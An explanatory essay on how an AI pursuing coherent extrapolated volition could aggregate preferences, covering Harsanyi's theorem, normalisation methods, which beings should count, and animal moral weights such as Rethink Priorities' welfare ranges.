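The LessWrong post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that a powerful AI serving humanity has to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, because under any other rule it might make a choice that is worse for everyone. The argument requires only a weaker Pareto condition and one pair of options on which everybody agrees. The post argues that such a pair almost certainly exists, since even bitter enemies care about something besides harming each other. It also argues against adding a term for equality, because people's aversion to risk is already part of their utilities.

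The weak point is the assumption that both humans and the AI satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Actual humans violate them, though a commenter suggests that extrapolation would first make their preferences consistent. To satisfy them, the AI needs a complete ranking, which Yudkowsky's AI lacks because it refrains from acting where volitions do not cohere.

Another commenter objects on grounds of fairness. Suppose one agent wants to turn 90% of the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn 90% of it into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of success. A coin toss would give each a 50% chance, while certain victory for either would leave the other worse off than fighting. An AI that must leave neither agent worse off than fighting has to prefer the toss to both certain outcomes, which violates independence in the same way as the coin toss over the field. One reply is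 that the agents could toss a coin first and then build an AI that pursues the winner's aims. That AI would satisfy the axioms, but the fairness would come from the agents' agreement to toss the coin, not from the AI's utility function. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against careless departures from a weighted sum, but people who care about fair chances have a reason to reject one of its premises.

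Sen objected in 1976 that utilities derived from gambles need not measure welfare, and Weymark later formalised the objection. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare, as it might be if people are cautious about risking it. Raising one person's welfare from 0 to 4 adds 2 to total utility. Raising another's from 100 to 121 adds only 1, though the gain in welfare is more than five times as large. Harsanyi's sum with equal weights ranks the first change higher, while a utilitarian who adds up welfare would prefer the second. The objection matters less for CEV, which combines what people want, than for a designer who counts cows because they can suffer. That designer could not work out how much a cow's pain matters compared with a human's, even from a complete record of which gambles the cow would take.

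Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe Harsanyi's theorem as the usual technical argument for giving an AI the combined preferences of humanity, but they reject that conclusion. They note that "preference" covers different things. If users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, adding up their answers may measure their immediate enjoyment but reveals little about what they think is right overall. Developers who train models on feedback from many raters already combine judgements in this way. The procedure is equivalent to a Borda count, so its unit is a step in a ranking, which nobody chose as a measure of welfare.

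Even one person may be unable to rank some options, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that comparisons between people need an ethical justification that utility theory cannot supply. They accept that some of these comparisons are possible. If one person's refusal to wear a mask would make another severely ill, the illness plainly matters more than the inconvenience. They also doubt that any AI could compute the best plan for humanity, or that companies and governments would build one that served everybody impartially. These practical doubts count against having a single AI pursue a weighted sum of preferences, as CEV proposes, but they do not show that the weighted sum is the wrong ideal.

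Their alternative is to have many AI systems follow norms that the people affected negotiate. This does not need a single scale, because people can agree on a norm without agreeing on how much each of them gains. It works less well for a cow, because the humans negotiating for her would still have to judge how much her interests matter compared with their own.

### Range normalisation

A designer who still wants to add utilities needs a common unit. Pivato notes that using money favours the rich, who tend to get less utility from each extra dollar. Money also doesn't work for a cow, which has none. Range normalisation instead sets each being's worst option at 0 and its best at 1. Economists call the rule that adds these scores relative utilitarianism. The neighbours' scores already run from 0 to 10, so range normalisation only divides them by ten, and the meadow still wins.

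In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed that this rule is the only one that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's axioms applied to lotteries. The main change is to independence of irrelevant alternatives, which they weakened so that the collective ranking can respond to how strongly people hold their preferences. The abstract explains that this was necessary because the only evidence that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x is how both of them compare x and y with other options.

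Those other options can therefore change the result. Suppose someone proposes a paddock for the neighbours' field. On the old scale, Cleo would score it at 40, while Ada and Ben would score it at 0. Cleo's range would then be four times as wide, so all her other scores would shrink to a quarter of what they were.

| | Orchard | Pond | Meadow | Paddock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
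| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Total | **1.2** | 1.1 | 1.15 | 1 |

The orchard now wins. The paddock comes last, but its presence on the list costs Cleo the meadow.

Dhillon's *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (1995) derived the same rule from anonymity, a weak form of independence and an axiom that extends the Pareto principle to groups. Börgers and Choo later found a counterexample to a result used in her 1998 version, and Karni and Weymark regard it as an open question whether that derivation is correct.

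Karni and Weymark offer a simpler one, which adds a single axiom to Harsanyi's. They measure the strength of a preference by probability. Ada finds the pond as good as a 10% chance of the orchard, her best option, and a 90% chance of her worst, so her preference for the orchard over the pond has a strength of 0.9. Under their impartiality axiom, if two individuals have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, the collective should be indifferent too. By Harsanyi's theorem, a set of positive weights describes the collective ranking. If Ada gains d and Ben loses d, collective indifference requires Ada's weight times d to equal Ben's weight times d, so their weights are equal. The independent prospects condition guarantees that such a conflict exists for every pair of individuals, so everyone has the same weight.

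Karni and Weymark's axiom itself sets the unit for comparing individuals. They acknowledge that their measure treats individuals as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not. They defend this as an ethical principle, which is easier to accept among humans than between a human and an insect. If an insect's best and worst experiences are both very faint, range normalisation still counts the difference between them as equal to the difference between human joy and human agony.

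### Variance normalisation

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reject range normalisation. They mainly discuss how a person who is unsure which moral theory is true can weigh the theories against each other, but the same mathematics applies to combining different people's preferences. They want a unit that gives every theory, or every person, an equal say.

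In their example, Sophie gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and 99% to a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Under range normalisation, the lie is as bad on the first theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the second, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her credence in the first theory is only 0.000001%. Everyday choices span the whole range of a theory that sorts everything into permitted and forbidden, while most of the utilitarian theory's range covers extreme outcomes that hardly ever arise. The same would be true of two people who thought in these ways.

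Variance normalisation uses all the options to set the unit. If there are n equally weighted options and m is a being's average utility, the variance is the sum of (u(x) − m)² over all options, divided by n. The designer divides each being's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so that everyone's utilities have a variance of 1. The standard deviations of the neighbours' original scores are about 4.5 for Ada and Ben and 4.3 for Cleo, so the rescaling changes little and the meadow wins again.

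In the first of their two arguments for the method, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord treat a person's utilities for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on a sum, so the distance from a person's point to the nearest point of complete indifference can measure how much say that person has. With ordinary straight-line distance, equal say means equal variance. If distance is instead the largest difference on any single option, equal say means equal range. If distance is the sum of the differences, equal say means an equal average distance from the median option, a method they call MADAM.

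Their second argument concerns how much a theory gains from a tiny increase in its weight when nobody knows how the remaining weight is divided or which options will be available. If the gain is the expected improvement in the decision by the theory's own standard, equal gains require equal variance. If the gain is only the chance of changing the decision, equal gains require an equal mean absolute difference, which is the average gap in value between two options picked at random. They tentatively favour variance because it is the only method that both arguments support, though they concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right kind of distance.

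### The single-option voter

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg applies these methods to a powerful AI. He imagines Bob, who wants one outcome and finds all the others equally bad. With N equally weighted options, Bob assigns 1 to his favourite and 0 to the rest, so his average utility is 1/N and his standard deviation is √(N − 1)/N. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between his favourite and the rest N/√(N − 1), or about √N when N is large. Someone who assigns 1 to half the options and 0 to the other half has a standard deviation of 1/2, so her gap is 2.

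With 10,000 options, Bob's gap is slightly more than 100. If 50 people of the other kind all think his favourite is bad and agree on a good alternative, their gaps add up to exactly 100, so his favourite narrowly wins, but it would lose if there were 51 of them.

| Unit, with 10,000 options | Bob's gap | Gap of someone who likes half the options | Such people needed to match Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
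| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 100 | 2 | about 50 |
| Mean absolute difference | 5,000 | 2 | about 2,500 |
| MADAM | 10,000 | 2 | 5,000 |

Variance normalisation gives Bob this power because he is indifferent between the other 9,999 options. He has no influence on the choice between any two of them, and the method compensates by giving him great influence over the one he cares about. This would be reasonable if decisions usually involved a few options picked at random, because Bob's favourite would rarely be among them. But an AI that can bring about any of the 10,000 options can always choose Bob's favourite.

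Bob's advantage also depends on how many options other people like. If someone likes k of the options and finds the rest equally bad, and k is a small share of N, her gap is about √(N/k), so Bob outweighs about √k people like her. He can outweigh eight billion such people only if each likes at least about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ options. Cederborg argues that ordinary people like vast numbers of options, because anyone who wants a world full of pleasant lives will also like the countless worlds that differ from it only in small details. There can be just as many AI designs. If each person has a delegate with anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes, two delegates alone allow about 10⁴⁰ designs.

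Few people have preferences like Bob's, but one would be enough to cause the problem, and that person might want the AI to hurt everyone else. If artificial minds' preferences count too, someone could also deliberately build a mind with preferences like Bob's. Cederborg notes that the problem does not arise when one person weighs moral theories, because she is choosing among a few actions.

Range normalisation avoids the problem, since Bob's gap is never more than 1. Its drawback, besides the trouble with Sophie's theories, is that a single terrible option can take away almost all of a being's influence over ordinary choices. Suppose somebody adds an option that would be agony for Ada, at −990 on her original scale. Her range grows from 10 to 1,000, and her preference for the orchard over the meadow shrinks from 1 to 0.01. Variance normalisation preserves more of her influence. If the terrible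 option is one of 10,000 and the rest resemble the original three, her standard deviation rises only from about 4.5 to 11. But the same insensitivity to a single extreme option gives Bob his power.

The designer could also count options differently, for instance by treating nearly identical worlds as one option. If this leaves 100 groups, Bob's gap falls to about 10 and he outvotes only five people who each like half the groups. But someone then has to decide which worlds are nearly identical, and Bob's favourite may differ from similar worlds only in a detail that matters to nobody else. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose weighting options by how probable they would have seemed before any evidence. That could widen Bob's gap, because the gap grows as the prior probability of his favourite falls, and a very specific outcome has a tiny prior probability.

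In *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, Armstrong tests normalisations against cloning indifference, the axiom that duplicating an option should make no difference. Range normalisation satisfies this axiom, but variance normalisation violates it. With only two options, variance normalisation gives everyone who prefers one of them a gap of 2 between the options' utilities. If someone then adds 9,998 copies of the option Bob rejects, his gap rises to about 100.

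Another method normalises preferences separately for each decision, using only the options then available. When there are two options, the gap between them is the same size for everyone who is not indifferent, so Bob has no more influence than anyone else. But this is majority voting, which produces the neighbours' cycle again. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that every method of this kind produces cycles, and add that such methods prevent anyone from treating one decision as more important than another.

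Armstrong worked on the problem with all three of them, and in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* he calls that work a failure in a certain sense, because no method clearly came out ahead. He also notes that, outside a dictatorship, every normalisation that respects the Pareto principle depends on irrelevant alternatives and can be manipulated by lying. A designer can choose which of these faults to accept, but the utilities themselves contain no unit that everyone has to recognise as fair.

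### Approximate comparisons

Some decisions can be made without an exact unit. Pivato observes that hardly anyone would deny that Zara is better off than Juan if she and her family are healthy and safe while he and his are suffering in a concentration camp. He asks how much we can conclude from such rough comparisons without a precise scale. In his approximate form of utilitarianism, the designer keeps a range of weightings that might be right, and ranks one option above another only if it is better under every one.

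If Ada and Ben each have a weight of 1 and Cleo has a weight of w, the totals are 10 + 8w for the orchard, 11 for the pond and 9 + 10w for the meadow. The orchard beats the pond if w is above 1/8, the meadow beats the pond if w is above 1/5, and the meadow beats the orchard if w is above 1/2.

| What the designer knows about w | What follows |
|---|---|
| Between 0.6 and 1 | The meadow is best |
| Between 1/4 and 1 | The pond is worst, but the orchard and the meadow remain unranked |
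| Between 1/10 and 1 | No two options can be ranked |

The Pareto principle ranks none of these pairs, but even a vague estimate can rule out the pond. Sen had proposed a similar method in 1970, with a scale running from no comparability, where only the Pareto principle applies, to full comparability, where ordinary utilitarianism applies. As the range of possible weights narrows, more pairs of options can be ranked.

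Pivato describes two ways to understand the remaining gaps. There may be a true comparison that nobody knows, or there may be no fact about who gains more. In the first case, the designer could assign probabilities to the possible scales and maximise the expected total, which would complete the ranking. But the result can depend on whose unit the designer holds fixed. Suppose Ada and Ben each have a weight of 1, and Cleo's weight is equally likely to be 1/4 or 1, for an average of 0.625. The meadow then beats the orchard by 15.25 to 15. If the designer instead fixes Cleo's weight at 1, Ada and Ben's weight is equally likely to be 4 or 1, for an average of 2.5. The orchard then beats the meadow by 33 to 32.5.

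Comparisons between pairs can also be linked to cover a whole group. Pivato reports a result by Manel Baucells and Lloyd Shapley for groups that follow an extended Pareto rule. Under this rule, if two separate groups agree on a ranking, they must keep it when they merge. The whole group then has a complete ranking if a chain of pairs with exact exchange rates connects all its members. For example, an exact rate between Ada and Ben and another between Ben and Cleo would be enough for a complete ranking for all three as a group.

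It is harder to extend such a chain to other species. Pivato argues that people already compare different minds when they remember earlier selves or choose between future ones, for example by deciding whether to undergo psychotherapy. His model covers all possible human minds, but no person can remember being a cow. He also assumes that, however well off one person is, any other person could be clearly better off or clearly worse off than that. A being with only faint feelings would not fit this assumption, because it could never be better off than a very happy human.

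## Deciding which beings count and weighting them by sentience

A designer has to decide which beings count before putting their preferences on a common scale. CEV starts with all living humans. A designer could choose a narrower group, such as the people who contributed to building the AI, or a wider one that includes the dead, future people, animals or digital minds.

### Living humans and the alternatives

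Arbital's case for counting only living humans relies on a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without negotiating because it stands out. "The people who are still alive" is easy to state and covers everybody in current politics. Arbital grants that some of the dead, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, have a fair claim, and that their volitions would be far less alien than an animal's. But the dead cannot complain about being excluded, and the living can add them later.

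The Arbital entry includes very young children, uncontacted tribes and people frozen in the hope of revival, even though they have no more power than the dead. They will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might object if the designers ignored them, and exceptions would complicate the boundary. The entry also appeals to the intuition that ignoring powerless living people is worse than ignoring powerless dead ones.

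Baum shows that "all living humans" still includes some hard cases. Elections exclude children, but about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and leaving them out would shift the group's views on subjects where young and old disagree. Some people would exclude murderers and violent psychopaths, but someone would then have to define who is unfit, and ideas about madness have changed greatly over time.

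Future people could vastly outnumber the living, since the Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years. Baum expects an AI that serves only the present generation to neglect them, because people tend to value future events less than present ones. Parents protect their own children's interests, but nobody has the same attachment to people born ten thousand years from now. Such an AI might let the living use up irreplaceable resources.

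The reader who disputed Arbital's choice in a comment doubts that any weighting is a strong Schelling point. The entry's goal is for people to cooperate instead of fighting over AI, and the commenter argues that the natural way to achieve this is to give each individual enough influence to have no reason to defect. Equal weights would give almost every researcher, investor and regulator a reason to defect, because they would have far less influence than they have now. Weighting people by their present influence might therefore prevent conflict better.

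The commenter also imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting to behave decently. They could divide all resources equally among living humans or do nothing, but people would have justified objections to both. AI might create so much wealth that shares hardly matter to anyone who just wants a happy, normal life, but many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and their aims compete for resources.

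Weighting beings by their influence might prevent conflict, but it would give infants almost no weight and cows none. It would also reward anyone who seized power before the procedure began.

### Yudkowsky's replies on mammals

In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky gives three replies to people who want CEV to extrapolate all mammals. The first is that they could be wrong about mammals' moral importance, and including mammals from the start might make the mistake permanent. If nearly everyone would decide on reflection that mammals should count, extrapolating only humans will lead to that result anyway.

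The second reply is that people could care about animals' welfare and still regret giving power to the animals' extrapolated volitions. In Yudkowsky's example, the animals outvote the humans and choose a world in which they rule as god-emperors over other animals, who suffer.

The third concerns fairness between humans. Some people care about animals and others don't, and the programmers have no reason to side with either group. Those who care can use some of their influence to protect animals. Yudkowsky thinks a small minority could succeed, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for everyone. If 5 people in 100 oppose cruelty with a strength of 100 each, and the other 95 favour it with a strength of 1 each, the opponents win by 500 to 95. If the 95 favour it with a strength of 6 each, the opponents lose by 570 to 500.

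Yudkowsky admits that his first two replies would equally justify extrapolating only the project's contributors, since they too could be wrong to include everyone else and might regret it. His third reply distinguishes other humans from mammals, because humans can support, obstruct or resent the project and mammals cannot. This explains why the builders need other humans' consent, but mammals can still suffer from what they build, even though they cannot withhold consent.

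### Extending CEV to all sentient beings

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes sentientist coherent extrapolated volition (SCEV). Under SCEV, an AI would do what all present and future sentient beings would agree on wanting if they thought longer and in better conditions. The AI would build a model of each being's mind and extrapolate that model, leaving the being itself unchanged.

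Moret compares ordinary CEV with two narrower schemes, one extrapolating only men and the other only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Designers who could include everyone would be wrong to risk either scheme, even though men or the executive might care equally about all humans after enough reflection. He argues that animals face a greater risk under CEV than the excluded humans would under these schemes, because people tend to care most about those who resemble them and already cause farmed animals immense suffering for taste.

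The stakes could also be far higher. An AI that neglected nonhumans might spread wild animals to other planets, run simulations full of suffering minds or create sentient subprograms to do its work. Moret calls such outcomes risks of astronomical suffering, meaning far more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth. Digital minds are especially at risk because they may be easy to copy. Wild animals and digital minds could also go on suffering without anyone intervening, while humans would try to resist or escape. An observer may also fail to notice that an unfamiliar mind is suffering.

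Under SCEV, the volitions of potential victims would directly oppose their suffering. Moret gives the same answer to the worry that predators would add violent preferences to the group, since their prey would have even stronger preferences against being eaten. He answers Yudkowsky's first point by arguing that beings should be included if there is a non-negligible chance they are sentient, because some chance of harming a being is worse than none.

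Extrapolating an animal's volition is harder to define. Moret concedes that nobody knows what a squirrel would want after gaining far more knowledge and reasoning ability, but adds that humans cannot work out their own extrapolated volitions either. A squirrel would need much more added than a human would, however. Fred's preference for the diamond determines what he would choose if he knew where it was, but a squirrel's present desires determine very little about what it would think of space travel, so much would depend on how the designers chose to add the missing abilities. Yudkowsky's plan to give less weight to volitions that are remote from the present being would probably leave the squirrel with little influence.

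Moret does not conclude that anyone should build SCEV. A small mistake could be worse under a more ambitious scheme, for instance if the AI created vast numbers of digital minds but failed to detect their pain, or pursued the exact opposite of what all sentient beings wanted. Trying to impose SCEV on people who preferred CEV might also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. Moret addresses his case to readers who already accept that animals matter and doubt only that they need direct standing.

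### Could ants outvote humans?

There are roughly 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for every human. If ants are sentient and each sentient being has equal weight, human preferences hardly affect the total.

In online comments, Moret answers that SCEV would give equal consideration to interests, which does not mean equal weight for every being. The AI would estimate how likely a being is to have morally relevant interests and multiply that probability by how strong the interests would be. He had to cut this passage from the published paper.

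The discount would have to be very steep to keep ants from outweighing humans. If ants have a 10% chance of sentience and interests a thousandth as strong as a human's, each ant counts for one ten-thousandth of a human. All ants together then count as much as two trillion humans, 250 times the current population. They would match humanity only if each ant counted for about 1/2,500,000 of a human.

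Moret also answers that extrapolated ants may not want what ants want now. They might want actual ants to gain superhuman abilities, and the AI would look for an outcome that satisfied both their volitions and those of humans. He thinks the AI would cause human extinction only if no physically possible outcome satisfied the volitions more coherently. He calls this unlikely but not impossible, and says the exchange lowered his confidence in implementing SCEV.

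### Interests and a say

An AI can give weight to a being's interests, meaning what makes its life go better or worse, without giving the being a say in what happens to everyone. Parents usually give a baby no say about vaccination, even if they choose it entirely for the baby's sake. Yudkowsky's second reply depends on this distinction, because it allows people to care about animals without giving animals' volitions power over the Earth.

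A weighted sum could count a cow's welfare under each outcome or the score that her extrapolated volition would give that outcome. The two are similar for an actual cow, who mostly wants grass, comfort and company. An extrapolated cow might also have opinions about human marriage or the colonisation of Mars, and those opinions would count only if the sum used her scores.

Moret invokes the democratic principle that everyone a decision affects has a claim to representation. But most of his case against astronomical suffering requires only the victims' interest in avoiding pain. An AI could give that interest great weight without extrapolating hens' views on anything else. The designers would then have to decide in advance what counts as a hen's interest, and they could get it wrong, which is the kind of human error extrapolation is meant to correct.

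Separating the two also changes the problem with ants. If ants have interests but no say, their numbers cannot give them control over matters that do not affect them, but their interests could still outweigh human interests in any conflict over land.

Some methods count animals only indirectly, through what humans want for them. *Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits* (2025), a report on assessing British government policy, scores farm animals' welfare from 0 to 100 and surveys food shoppers to find out what they would pay to raise the scores of six types of animal. If shoppers stopped caring about hens, this method would assign no benefit to better hen housing, however much the hens suffered.

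### Proxies for beings that cannot state preferences

A hen cannot rank the uses of a field, so the designer needs a proxy, such as a person who speaks for her or a measurement used in place of her answer. Baum thinks excluding children from the group may do little harm if their parents are in it, since parents invest heavily in their children's success. An animal's owner is a less reliable representative, because a farmer who knows a great deal about hens may still profit from keeping them in small cages.

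Experiments can replace some of the guesswork. Researchers can let a hen choose between two kinds of floor, or make a door heavier and record how hard she pushes to reach a nest. If she pushes harder for the nest than for extra space, that is evidence that she wants the nest more. But these experiments only compare one hen's preferences with each other, and Sen's theorem shows that such comparisons are not enough to add up the utilities of different beings.

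*Welfare comparisons within and across species* explains why better measurements do not close this gap by themselves. If one animal has twice as much of a stress hormone as another, it may be suffering more, or its body may release more of the hormone for the same amount of suffering. A researcher can assume that similar animals have similar experiences when their bodies respond in the same way, but this assumption is much safer for two hens than for a hen and an octopus.

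### Rival ways of weighting a hen

The simplest rule gives every being equal weight. It satisfies anonymity and requires only a head count, but it makes the result depend on which species is most numerous.

The philosopher Peter Singer defends equal consideration of equal interests. In his example, a slap that makes a baby cry may hardly hurt a horse, whose skin is thicker. But causing the horse as much pain as the slap causes the baby would be equally bad, if there were equally little reason for it. In his view, species makes no difference in itself, though it may affect how much a being can suffer or lose.

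The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that moral status comes in degrees. On his view, a human's pain can matter more than a hen's equally intense pain because humans have more developed mental capacities. If a hen had a tenth of a human's status, ten units of her pain would count as one. This weighting could keep large numbers of simple animals from outweighing humans. But a being with greater capacities than humans might then have a higher status than humans do. Kagan also has to explain why humans with severe cognitive disabilities do not have the same status as animals with similar abilities. Part of his answer is that these humans could have been persons, which he counts toward their status.

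Researchers have tried to quantify such differences using neuron counts, the probability of sentience and welfare ranges. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare a being can have at a given time. The table shows how much a hen would count relative to a human under each measure.

| Basis for the weight | A hen's weight if a human's is 1 |
|---|---|
| Equal weight per being | 1 |
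| Equal consideration of interests | 1 for an interest of equal strength |
| Graded status | Below 1, even for an interest of equal strength |
| Neuron count | About 0.0026 |
| Mean estimated probability of sentience | 0.876 |
| Median estimated welfare range, adjusted for sentience | 0.332 |

A human has about 86 billion neurons, a hen about 220 million and a honeybee about a million. Counting neurons is much easier than measuring feelings, but many neurons may serve functions unrelated to feeling, such as calculation. Brobin (2026) adds in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* that neurons differ in size, firing rate and number of connections, so two animals with equal counts could have very different experiences.

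A being's weight need not be directly proportional to its number of neurons. A commenter on Brobin's post calculates weights by raising that number to some power, and considers exponents from 0 to 2 reasonable.

| Exponent | Hen | Honeybee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.188 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.000012 |
| 2 | 0.0000065 | 0.00000000014 |

The commenter picked 0.188 because it closely reproduces published welfare-range estimates. It is not an independent check on them, because animals with more neurons also tend to have more of the abilities researchers looked for when they made the estimates.

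The probability that a being is sentient is distinct from how strongly it would feel if it were. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives mean probabilities of 0.925 for pigs, 0.876 for chickens, 0.783 for octopuses and 0.466 for bees. The bee estimate is extremely uncertain, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.038 and 0.905. A being may be almost certain to be sentient but have only faint feelings, while another may be unlikely to be sentient but capable of agony if it is. Weighting by probability alone would give the first much more weight, without accounting for how much either could suffer.

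### Estimating welfare ranges

The research organisation Rethink Priorities published the best-known estimates of welfare ranges in 2023, covering 11 farmed species. It assumed hedonism, the view that welfare consists entirely of good and bad experiences, and unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare matter equally whoever has them. Under these assumptions, differences in welfare range depend only on how intense each species' pleasure and pain can be.

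No agreed method exists for measuring that intensity, so the researchers began with theories about what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals to learn or to compare options. They then listed more than 100 traits that might indicate variation in these functions, searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait and combined the results in several models. They also partly accounted for the speed of experience, using the rate at which a flickering light starts to look continuous to an animal. Finally, they adjusted the estimates for each species' probability of sentience.

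| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

A human's range is 1, so the figures above 1 mean that an octopus or a shrimp might feel more intensely than a human. The chicken figure compares the intensity of experiences at one time and leaves out length of life, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. An animal with half a human's range and a lifespan of 10 years has a sixteenth of the total capacity for welfare of a human who lives for 80 years.

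Rethink Priorities illustrates the use of these numbers with a simplified case. Suppose human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −5 to 5, a range 10% as wide. If a hen's welfare is −2.5 in a conventional cage and −1.25 in a cage-free barn, moving her improves it by 1.25. A year of full human health counts as 50, so moving 40 hens for a year does as much good as one such year. If the published estimates for chickens replace the assumed 10%, the number of hens needed is about 12 at the median, 5 at the 95th percentile and 2,000 at the 5th.

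A designer who uses range normalisation could multiply each being's scores by its welfare range, to correct for differences in how intensely beings feel. The philosopher Tatjana Višak denies that species differ in their capacity for welfare, and Faria (2024) reviews her book on the subject in *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*. If Višak is right, the correction is unnecessary.

#### Objections to the estimates

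Brobin argues that people place too much confidence in these numbers. The main model adds up traits that researchers classify as present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos both count as "social" although bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. Some species may score poorly only because few people have studied them. A list of 5,000 traits instead of 48 might favour animals with more sophisticated minds, and some traits might multiply one another's effects instead of adding to them. Some traits may also not matter. Anxiety might increase an animal's range, or it might block out other feelings and leave the most intense ones unchanged.

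Bob Fischer, who led the project, agreed with these limitations in a reply below Brobin's post. He called them toy models that nobody should trust on their own, and said he had never taken the precise numbers very seriously. Correcting for a lack of research would raise some estimates, and measuring degrees of each trait would lower others. He defended the general approach because he thinks that, if hedonism is true, differences between species are probably small, and anyone who claims a large difference should have to justify it. Much of the dispute is about this starting assumption, because a list of traits will do little to persuade someone who begins by expecting an insect's experiences to be extremely faint.

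Rejecting the philosophical assumptions also changes the figures. Rethink Priorities estimates that rejecting hedonism might reduce the animal estimates by about two thirds. It considers graded moral status very hard to defend but accepts that anyone who believes in it should discount the estimates further. Fischer explains in *New Open Access Book* that a moral weight is roughly the adjustment that makes the estimated impact of helping animals comparable with that of other work. A welfare range can serve as a moral weight only under contested assumptions.

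Rethink Priorities itself finds it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, but it kept that result because the estimates overlap and it had no principled way to correct them. The project's later book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, puts shrimp at about 0.27, nearly nine times the earlier median, while chickens rise only to about 0.40.

*Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* argues that if the project's assumptions were extended to much simpler organisms, microorganisms would matter far more than humans. The post adds that, as its author understands it, Fischer does not think the method applies to silkworms or anything as simple. The method therefore needs a limit on how simple an organism it can cover, but ants are close to wherever that limit might be. If an ant had even the silkworm's median of 0.002, all ants together would count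 for 5,000 times as much as all humans.

### The two-envelopes problem

Suppose a designer thinks a hen is equally likely to be worth one human or 0.01 of a human. The result of averaging these possibilities depends on whether worth is measured in humans or in hens.

| Calculation | If they are equal | If a hen is worth 0.01 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a hen in human units | 1 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
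| Value of a human in hen units | 1 | 100 | 50.5 |

Averaged in human units, a hen is worth 0.505 of a human. Averaged in hen units, a human is worth 50.5 hens, which makes a hen worth about 0.02 of a human. If the designer can relieve the same degree of suffering in either one human or ten hens, the same beliefs favour the hens by 5.05 to 1 when averaged in human units and the human by 50.5 to 10 when averaged in hen units.

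The problem takes its name from a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. Someone holding either envelope can reason that the other is equally likely to contain twice or half as much, so they would gain 25% on average by switching. After switching, they could use the same reasoning to justify switching back.

Putting the hen calculations on a common scale shows where they differ. On this scale, let a human's value be h₁ if a hen and a human are worth the same, and h₂ if a hen is worth a hundredth of a human. The hen's expected value divided by the human's is then (h₁ + 0.01h₂)/(h₁ + h₂). Calculating in human units means assuming that h₁ and h₂ are equal, which gives 0.505. Calculating in hen units means assuming that the hen's value is the same in both cases, so h₂ is 100 times h₁ and the ratio is 2/101, or about 0.02. Other assumptions about h₁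 and h₂ can give any ratio between 0.01 and 1.

The right unit depends on what the designer is unsure about. If the designer is unsure whether hens feel pain as intensely as humans do, human pain is the same in either case, so human units make sense. If the designer is confident about the hen's raw pain but unsure whether human self-awareness makes the same injury a hundred times worse, the hen's value stays fixed and hen units make sense. If the designer is unsure whether to accept Singer's view or Kagan's, there may be no common unit, and the designer again faces the problem of normalising moral theories.

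Many estimates use human units because people know human experience directly. Hen units also fail if hens might not be sentient. If they aren't, a human is worth infinitely many hens, and even a tiny probability of this makes a human's average worth in hen units infinite. But familiarity with human pain does not prove that its moral importance is the same under every theory.

Some methods give the same answer in either unit. The geometric mean of 1 and 0.01 is 0.1, and that of 1 and 100 is 10, so both calculations make ten hens equal to one human. A median is also consistent when there is a single middle value. Neither is an expected value, so a designer who wants to maximise expected welfare needs some other reason to use them. Pivato's approximate method favours an option only if it is better under every possible weight. It would favour the hens only if there were more than 100 of them,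 and would leave the choice between ten hens and one human undecided.

### Utility monsters and copied minds

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gets far more utility from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. If Ada gains 1 from each loaf of bread and the monster always gains 1,000, maximizing the sum of utilities means giving the monster every loaf, so Ada starves even though her weight is still 1.

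In 2021, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued that digital minds could make weighing different beings' interests a practical problem. They used the term "super-beneficiaries" for beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. A digital mind might cost very little to run, think much faster than a human, or be designed to feel more intense pleasure. If moral status comes in degrees, such a mind might also have a higher status than any human, so an equal benefit to it would count for more.

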